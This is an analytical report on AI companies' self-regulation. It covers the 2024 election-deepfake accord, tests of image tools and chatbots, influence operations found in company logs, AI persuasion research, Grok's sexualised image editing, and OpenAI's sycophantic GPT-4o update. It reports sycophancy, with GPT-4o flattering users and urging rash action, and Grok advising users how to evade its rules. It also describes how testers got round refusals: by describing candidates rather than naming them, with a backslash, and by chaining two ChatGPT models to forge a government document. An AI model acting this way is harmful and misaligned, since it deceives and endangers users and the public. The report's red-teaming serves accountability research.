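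The companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, or about five. The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not reported. It rated generously, accepting every claim without checking it, keeping each company's best rating from the three occasions, and excusing companies from promises that did not fit their business, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm. Even so, it rated many commitments "partly met" because the answers were vague. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence that it was working with others. Google, by contrast, gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

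This is weaker evidence of implementation than the study of the White House commitments, in which the scorers at least looked for published proof. The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, with independent experts supervising the auditors. That would keep the auditors independent, but the accord would still have to contain promises they could test.

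### Did the tools refuse?

Testers can check some of the promised safeguards without the companies' help by asking a tool for something deceptive. The best-known test from 2024 is *Fake Image Factories*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published in March, within weeks of the signing. The group's researchers tried 40 prompts about the American presidential election on each of four image generators: Midjourney, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. Half the prompts asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and half for pictures of election fraud or voter intimidation.

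The researchers began with a plain request and then tried to get round any refusal, for instance by describing a candidate instead of naming him. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted a run as a failure if either attempt produced a realistic and misleading picture. The tools failed in 41% of the 160 runs. Verdict reports that Midjourney did worst, at 65%, and that the OpenAI and Microsoft tools blocked every prompt about candidates. If Midjourney had 40 of the runs, it failed 26, and the other three tools together failed about 40 of 120, or 33%.

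Those three tools came from companies that had signed the accord, which Midjourney had not. But the test came so soon after the accord that the gap probably reflects policies the companies already had. Midjourney later banned pictures of the candidates, but the ban was easy to evade. According to Dawn, the researchers sometimes only had to add a backslash to a prompt that Midjourney had blocked. They had also found at least six popular voice-cloning tools easy to manipulate.

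The accord's promises expired at the end of 2024, and companies have set their own policies since. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* describes the result as a "patchwork of restrictions", in which whether a user could get the picture depended on the company.

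By the American midterm elections of November 2026, chatbots had become much better at resisting false claims than at refusing to illustrate them. In August the Brennan Center published tests of the major chatbots, which Hendrix (2026) discussed with Lawrence Norden, a co-author, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The testers posed as believers in conspiracy theories about elections, such as rigged voting machines, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory. In September, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) similarly found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

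These theories are old, and models can draw on plenty of published evidence against them. Norden worries more about false claims that appear during a campaign, before anyone has investigated them. Half of the chatbots' responses in the Brennan Center's tests contained an error or a bad citation. In a separate study, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

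The Brennan Center's testers then asked for fake evidence. All the chatbots helped them work out what would make it convincing. When the testers asked for a hundred prompts to paste into any image generator, most of the chatbots refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote them. In an early run, Grok noted that some of the pictures could lead to civil unrest, but added that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Every image tool then produced at least some deceptive material. Norden gave no failure rate, so nobody can compare these results with the 41% from 2024.

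In one of his examples, testers got around a refusal by using two ChatGPT models. The first declined to forge a document from a federal agency about a cover-up of election fraud, but offered a version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fake. The testers accepted, then gave it to a faster model and asked it to remove the mark and change the name to the Department of Homeland Security, which it did at once. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have counted as a success for OpenAI.

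### Why there were few deepfakes in 2024

Despite these weak safeguards, the flood of deepfakes that many people had predicted for 2024 did not arrive, though the accord may not be the reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine *WIRED* had collected that year.

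A study of 78 uses of AI in elections found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, the study estimated that the same deception would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. It also cites a News Literacy Project count that found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American election.

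If liars can deceive voters without AI, a rule that stops AI tools from helping them will not prevent many lies, so the accord could have achieved little even if every company kept its promises. The tests also showed that in March 2024 anyone could get deceptive pictures from popular tools with modest effort, so refusals can't have been the main reason so few circulated.

Several other explanations would also account for the small number:

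- People feared the law. A fake recording of Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary in January 2024. The man who made it needed 20 minutes and a dollar, but the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Nobody repeated the trick on that scale.
- They feared for their reputation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational costs.
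- Distribution was the bottleneck. AI makes a false story cheaper to produce but does not find it an audience.
- The count was too low. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the database may have many gaps. A list from the German Marshall Fund, which started a few months earlier, has 133 entries.

A rough calculation shows how little the small number can tell us. Suppose that few deepfakes would have appeared with a probability of 90% if the accord had worked, and 80% if it had done nothing. Someone who was undecided beforehand, at 50%, should then put the chance that it worked at

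0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

The probabilities are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a low number of deepfakes is almost as likely under the rival explanations as under the accord. A drop in deceptive pictures from signatories' tools, but not from other companies' tools, would be better evidence. People whose requests were refused might also have switched to cheap fakes, in which case the companies' conduct would have improved without reducing harm.

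Fakes may not stay rare. *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes deepfake videos in midterm advertising, including ads by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. The entry is a machine-written summary and does not measure the videos' effect on voters. But a national party committee already has a large audience, so the difficulty of reaching one, which may have limited fakes in 2024, would not apply to it.

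### What companies see in their logs

Influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to sway public opinion, leave fewer public traces than a fake video does. They usually rely on text, which the accord did not cover. A social media platform can spot an operation once its posts appear. An AI company may spot it earlier, because its logs record what each account asked for and what the model produced.

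Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The operators used the same conversations to plan campaigns, choose targets, invent journalists and order articles. Some reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Others told Claude to remove signs of machine writing or to hide that a story came from a state news agency. Anthropic trains its detection systems to recognise such patterns. Its investigators then use public records, research by others and data from other platforms to look for the finished work.

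In one case, an account kept requesting articles in the same rigid format. Investigators found that about 70 supposedly independent news sites used the same hosting, and traced them to that account and to a French advertising agency. The table gives four of the nine cases. Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

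| Operation | Claude accounts removed | What it produced | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | 1 | Daily material for a radio station, and forged government documents | Category Four |
| French advertising agency | 1 | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Category Two |
| Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysia | 1 | A system to run about 1,000 fake accounts on X | Category Two |
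| Russian state media | 4 | Articles, captions and scripts | Some broadcast; one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views |

The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of an operation's size, since one account supplied 70 websites. Refusals did not end these operations. When Claude declined to help with a dossier meant to defame a Malaysian politician, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued the work.

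Anthropic reports that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement and the widest audiences came through established state broadcasters. This fits the argument that distribution is the bottleneck. But an operation that a company catches early will have a small audience for that reason alone, and the report can't include operations the company never caught.

The disruptions were also "early" only in a relative sense. The 70 websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network apparently ran for at least eleven more weeks. A former editor at Russian state media used Claude to amplify fabricated claims about Moldova's president before that country's election on 28 September 2025, and going by the same dates, Anthropic banned the editor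 after the vote.

OpenAI has published similar reports for more than two years. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers at least four covert influence operations, one of them Chinese, and stresses that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. An operator may write with one company's model, post on another company's network and host a website with a third, so each company sees only part of the campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes much suspicious activity as falling into a "gray zone". A request to translate a political text or build a news website could come from a propagandist or an ordinary journalist, and a company that banned everyone who made such requests would lose many honest customers.

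Logs are therefore valuable inside knowledge, but someone has to know what to look for in them. In the Central African case, Anthropic had the operator's requests on its own servers, but it started its review only after a tip from outsiders who knew the region. The tip came from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

Outsiders, for their part, cannot count what the companies missed. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose that a company finds 9 operations on its model and that independent investigators find 6, of which 2 are on both lists. The company then caught a third of the investigators' cases. If it catches a third of all operations, the total is about

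9 × 6 / 2 = 27,

and it missed 18. The figures are hypothetical, and the method requires the two searches to be independent, which they are not if one side tips off the other. Investigators would also need to know which operations used that company's model, and usually only its logs can settle that. An estimate of this kind would need the companies to let an independent body search a sample of their records, with users' names removed. Without one, a report that lists nine operations could mean that the company catches nearly all of them or very few.

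### How persuasive AI is

An influence operation that finds no audience does little harm, however good its writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI could sway the people it does reach, and does so more thoroughly than any earlier study. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, which included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

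In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them to support the proposal. Nobody told them which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and they then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political, and the effect of each persuader is the difference in ratings from that group.

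The human opponents were strong. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
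| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

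The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. The models normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, that number closely predicted how far opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

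The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither still had a measurable effect on donations. The points measure agreement with a proposal, so a shift of 1.9 points does not equal 1.9% of the vote. The participants were also paid to give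 the conversation their attention for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would give to a stranger's messages, and the experiments did not test votes for a candidate.

The results still weaken one part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They hold that it is extremely hard to convince people of false information that goes against their views, with or without AI. Yet 48% of the participants who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person. A policy proposal is easier to accept than a lie about one's own party, so both findings can be true. But the 78 cases were mostly pictures, recordings and videos that a person could fake without AI for a few hundred dollars. Holding conversations without AI is more expensive. The canvassers in the experiment earned £140 an hour, so 14 minutes of their time cost about £33, and a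 campaign that wanted a million such conversations would also have to recruit enough people to hold them.

Some operators have already tried this. In one case that Anthropic reports, the operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on the companies that build and deploy the models, because listeners can't reliably tell true claims from false ones. They also point out that if every campaign has the same AI, its developer gains power by deciding which positions it will argue for. The Munich promises did not cover text, so they would not have limited that power even while in force.

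## Grok and sexualised images of real people

X signed the Munich accord on election deepfakes, but neither X nor xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, joined either of the industry's two main pledges on AI-generated sexual images. In late December 2025, X gave users a tool for altering photographs with Grok. By one estimate, they posted about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

### Two promises that xAI did not make

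The older promise, Safety by Design, is meant to prevent sexual harm to children. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, and the organisation All Tech Is Human launched it in April 2024. Under its principles, developers should keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, test repeatedly whether a model will produce any, and guard against abuse after release. Thorn (2024) named nine companies that had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later. The list on Thorn's progress page (2025) still had those eleven names in May 2026, and xAI was not among them.

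The second promise also covers images of adults. On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI would source their training data responsibly and stress-test their models against producing sexual abuse images. They would also remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". The announcement does not mention xAI or X.

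The Safety by Design initiative has the better follow-up, because its members agreed to report their progress. But *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report to cover all eleven companies, is based on what the companies reported about themselves, which Thorn did not audit. Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the scheme's first year, credited the companies with blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to make harmful content and concluded that the approach works when companies apply it rigorously. The totals only weakly support that conclusion. Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models, had reported about 120,000 forbidden prompts by October 2024 and 252,000 by January 2025, but its detection may have improved or more people may have tried. In January 2025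 it still did not check new models for child-safety problems before hosting them, so joining the scheme did not guarantee basic precautions.

### From an editing tool to an outcry

Grok generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls on 28 December 2025, according to an "apology" that a user prompted it to write. A chatbot's account of its own conduct is poor evidence, but the public had little other evidence. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* found no acknowledgement from the company for days.

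On 29 December, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to The Independent. A user could give Grok a stranger's picture and ask it in a few words to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, xAI, initially joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

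xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day, as Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026) records. Britain, India and Malaysia also began inquiries in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

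### How many images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had also tested image generators before the 2024 election, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the result: 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X, which gives

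12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million.

With a sample this large, the total has a sampling error of only about 1% either way. The group's estimate of 23,338 images of children is less certain because it rests on only about 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and age is also hard to judge from a picture. If 50 of those 101 images actually showed adults, the true figure would be about half the estimate.

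In interpreting the figure of three million, what the group counted matters more than sampling error. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual positions and images with bodily fluids. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* says that the group did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented. The figure is therefore not a count of victims, because it may include images of invented people and of users who edited pictures of themselves.

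Other counts used narrower definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, looked for images made without consent and found about one a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. That rate would be more than 1,400 a day, while the count of three million works out at 190 a minute. The counts depend heavily on the definition and on which posts a researcher can see.

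xAI could have produced a much better figure. Its systems received the prompts and the original photographs, so its staff could have separated edits of real people from invented scenes, and counted the requests that Grok refused. They could also have counted images made in Grok's separate app, which studies of posts on X miss. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children. Outsiders had trouble studying even the public part: Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into such images.

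### Did the restrictions work?

Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could use it, but paying users could still make the images, according to a lawsuit Virginia filed in November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* describes xAI's announcement that its mid-January limits blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing in places where such pictures were illegal. Virginia alleges that users could still make non-consensual images through Grok's app and website.

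When Reuters tested Grok in February, after these changes, Grok still produced sexualised images even when reporters told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. A safeguard that fails after such a warning can't be relied on when a user doesn't mention consent or lies about it. Virginia's investigators later reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users on how to get around them.

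Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that anyone with the direct link could still view pictures from deleted posts.

By November the company was describing stricter limits. According to SDP Noticias' *X responde a la polémica por imágenes sexuales de menores*, X said it blocked all users worldwide from making edits that undress real people and screened prompts with classifiers. These limits would close some of the gaps that Reuters and Virginia described, but this is the company's own account and it includes no failure rate.

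Comparing Grok with the signatories' tools is harder. Virginia accuses xAI of leaving out protections that other developers had adopted, but that is one side's allegation in a lawsuit. Thorn's totals of blocked requests don't allow a comparison either, because they depend on how many people made such requests. A fair test would give every tool the same photographs of consenting volunteers and the same requests, then count the failures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this kind of design in its election test in 2024.

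### Slow cases and new laws

The main cases against the company were still open in late 2026.

| Authority | Legal basis | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Evidence gathered, no provisional decision (October) |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Undecided (3 December) |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection law | Lawsuits filed (23 November) |

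The European case bears most directly on self-regulation. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services, much like the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe. The law thus gave the duty to look for hazards to the company best placed to find them, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X's three risk reports never assessed Grok, its own chatbot. Eleven months after the episode, X had yet to face a decision over the omission.

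News' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026) reports that the American states accuse X, its owner SpaceX and SpaceX's AI division of misleading the public about Grok's safety. (SpaceX bought xAI in February and later renamed the division SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Virginia also argues that the January paywall brought in money from the abuse, and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company says it promptly tightened its protections when it learned of the misuse.

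The company has tried to place responsibility on users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first case of its kind. People are responsible for how they misuse a tool, but a developer can stop thousands of users with one change to its product, while a lawsuit reaches one user after the harm. In a separate case brought by the British lawmaker Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI-made images cannot breach a person's right to privacy.

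Two newer laws deal with the images more directly. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The removal duty should help victims who find their pictures, but it starts only after publication and doesn't require a developer to stop its model from making the image.

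The EU ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, acts earlier, when a system is sold. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that it covers AI systems sold for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. The ban can therefore cover a general chatbot that lacks such measures, even if its developer never meant it to undress anyone. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

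The ban may not cover many of the images from January. Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026) reports that it covers realistic material that shows identifiable people naked, in sexual acts or with intimate parts of the body visible, which would seem to leave out many bikini pictures. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect.

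### What a scheme can do about a firm outside it

Thorn relies partly on public pressure, which it creates by publishing progress reports. A firm that never joins has made no promises to report on, so it avoids that pressure.

A single developer that stays out of a self-regulation scheme can undo much of what the members achieve. Suppose 1,000 people want to make abusive images and are spread evenly across five tools. Four of the developers join a scheme, and their tools refuse every such request. If nobody switches tools, 200 people still succeed, and the scheme has cut the total by 80%. If half of the 800 people who are refused switch to the fifth tool, 600 succeed, and the cut is only 40%. Grok may have made matters worse than in this invented example, because it put the tool in front of people who might never have looked for one.

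Members have some power over outsiders when they control something the outsider needs. Google, which runs an app store, has agreed under Safety by Design to keep its services from widening access to harmful tools. Payment companies can refuse to process payments, as Cash App and Square said in 2024 they were doing for businesses that produce sexual abuse images. But a company would have to be willing to act against a large business partner or rival, and the principles set no penalty for declining.

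A self-regulatory scheme can also show courts and regulators what precautions are feasible. If several developers already screen prompts and test their models for this kind of abuse, a developer outside the scheme will find it harder to argue that such measures are unreasonable. Virginia's complaint makes such a comparison, and the European ban encourages one by requiring reasonable measures. In both cases, though, only a law can hold the outside developer accountable for doing less than the others.

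### Before or after the legal threats?

xAI imposed its main restrictions only after the outcry had begun, and the technical limits of 14 January came as governments were opening investigations. Because the outcry and the legal threat came together, the timing doesn't show whether xAI acted out of embarrassment or fear of the law. But xAI said it had blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where such pictures were illegal, so where at least that restriction applied depended on local law.

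In a clearer example involving a related problem, Ofcom used its legal powers to gather evidence and discovered that accounts without a confirmed adult age could sometimes see pornography on X that was supposed to be blocked for them. X changed its service after Ofcom raised the problem, before Ofcom had issued any finding or fine. The best evidence about the January restrictions would be the company's internal messages, which Virginia and Oregon can seek through their lawsuits.

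## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and reports from testers and users

xAI took eleven days to put its first limits on Grok's image editing. In April 2025 OpenAI had begun to withdraw a faulty update to ChatGPT within four. The update had made the GPT-4o model sycophantic: it flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed that something was wrong before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company went ahead.

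### How the update got through

OpenAI first trains a chat model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that get a high score. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also added fresher data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but it initially assessed that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the thumbs signal is only the most likely cause.

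Before the release, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with users who intended harm.

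For the remaining check, experienced staff chat with each new model to get a feel for it. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than this vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI did not say how many in its account. The testers' doubts should have outweighed the A/B test if they objected to only one update in ten and were usually right, but would have meant little if they objected to every update. A company can work out how much weight its testers' warnings deserve by recording them and what happened afterwards.

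The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as it should. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then users were also complaining publicly, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. In its account, OpenAI does not separate the effect of the complaints from that of its own monitoring.

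OpenAI promised several changes to its procedures:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to staff who try out the model.
- It would sometimes let volunteers use a new version before the general release.
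- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The first promise is the most important. It is also the hardest to check, because it does not specify how strong a tester's impression must be to stop a release. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, which is consistent with the promise. But Astra's fault appeared in tests, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do if its testers again had only a feeling that something was wrong.

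### Why ratings reward flattery

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, which is often because the answer was good. But people also like to hear that they are right. A simple model shows how training can turn this into a habit. Suppose that the score for an answer is

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where quality and approval run from 0 to 1 and w is the weight on approval. A frank answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 0.9. The frank answer then scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering answer 0.7 + 0.2w, so flattery wins once w is above 0.25. At a weight of 20%, training favours frankness by 0.76 to 0.74. At 30% the two scores change places. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change to the mix of signals can tip a model from one style to the other.

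Users also rate a reply before they know how its advice turns out, which makes the problem worse. A user who asks whether to leave a job tonight may click thumbs-up on an enthusiastic reply, and the rating stays the same if they regret leaving a month later. In its first explanation, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Someone who wrongly believes that their neighbours are spying on them may even judge a reply that agrees to be more accurate than one that expresses doubt. The users whom flattery could harm most may therefore give it the highest ratings.

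The A/B test could not correct this, because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval will do well in a test of approval, even if it has other flaws. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more valuable than they seemed because they came from a different kind of evidence. Written complaints are valuable for the same reason, since the writer has to describe what is wrong.

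### OpenAI's figures on vulnerable users

OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October it published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. It also reported the effect of an update to its newer model, GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

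| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Fall in poor responses in real use | Pass rate on OpenAI's hard test, before and after | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

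OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so 0.07% is 350,000 people and 0.15% is 750,000. Some people appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because a search for something so rare will also flag people who are in no danger. Signs of distress in a conversation also don't mean that ChatGPT caused the distress.

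The rates help explain why an A/B test can miss this kind of harm. If 100,000 people tried a new version for a week, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the new version seriously harmed all 70, their reactions would barely change the average across all 100,000.

The improvements are harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, then used them both to train the model and to measure its progress. This is better than asking users whether they liked an answer, but it has a similar weakness, because a mistake in the guides would affect both the training and the test. OpenAI also reported how much the rate of poor responses fell in real use, but not the starting rate. A 65% drop could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a dangerous reply.

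Of OpenAI's figures, the clinicians' ratings come closest to an outside check. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer poor ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They were not fully independent, because they belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some of its members also wrote ideal answers for the company. They agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the ratings. The automated tests showed larger improvements but used a different baseline, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict. The clinicians' smaller figures are still a reason not to rely on the largest improvement reported.

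Outside testers can put the same difficult prompts to successive models without OpenAI's help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this in 2025 with 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 43% for GPT-4o. It tested GPT-5 before the October update, so the result cannot refute OpenAI's claims about that update, but it does show that a newer model is not automatically safer. Repeating the test on each version, with clinicians whom OpenAI neither chose nor paid, would be a much better check on the claimed improvement. Even then, outsiders could not estimate how often these failures occur in real use, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

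### What the lawsuits add

The families of users who died have made some of those conversations public. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first such suit against the company. Seven more suits followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The model was released in May 2024, so these claims concern its general behaviour and not just the few days of the April update, and restoring the previous version would not have addressed them.

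By late 2026 the litigation had spread well beyond the first families:

- In February a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases from across California. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) notes that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. By June at least 18 related suits were part of the proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.
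- In April a federal judge let a separate case continue over a man who killed his mother and himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the ruling was about whether the case duplicated one in state court. It did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.
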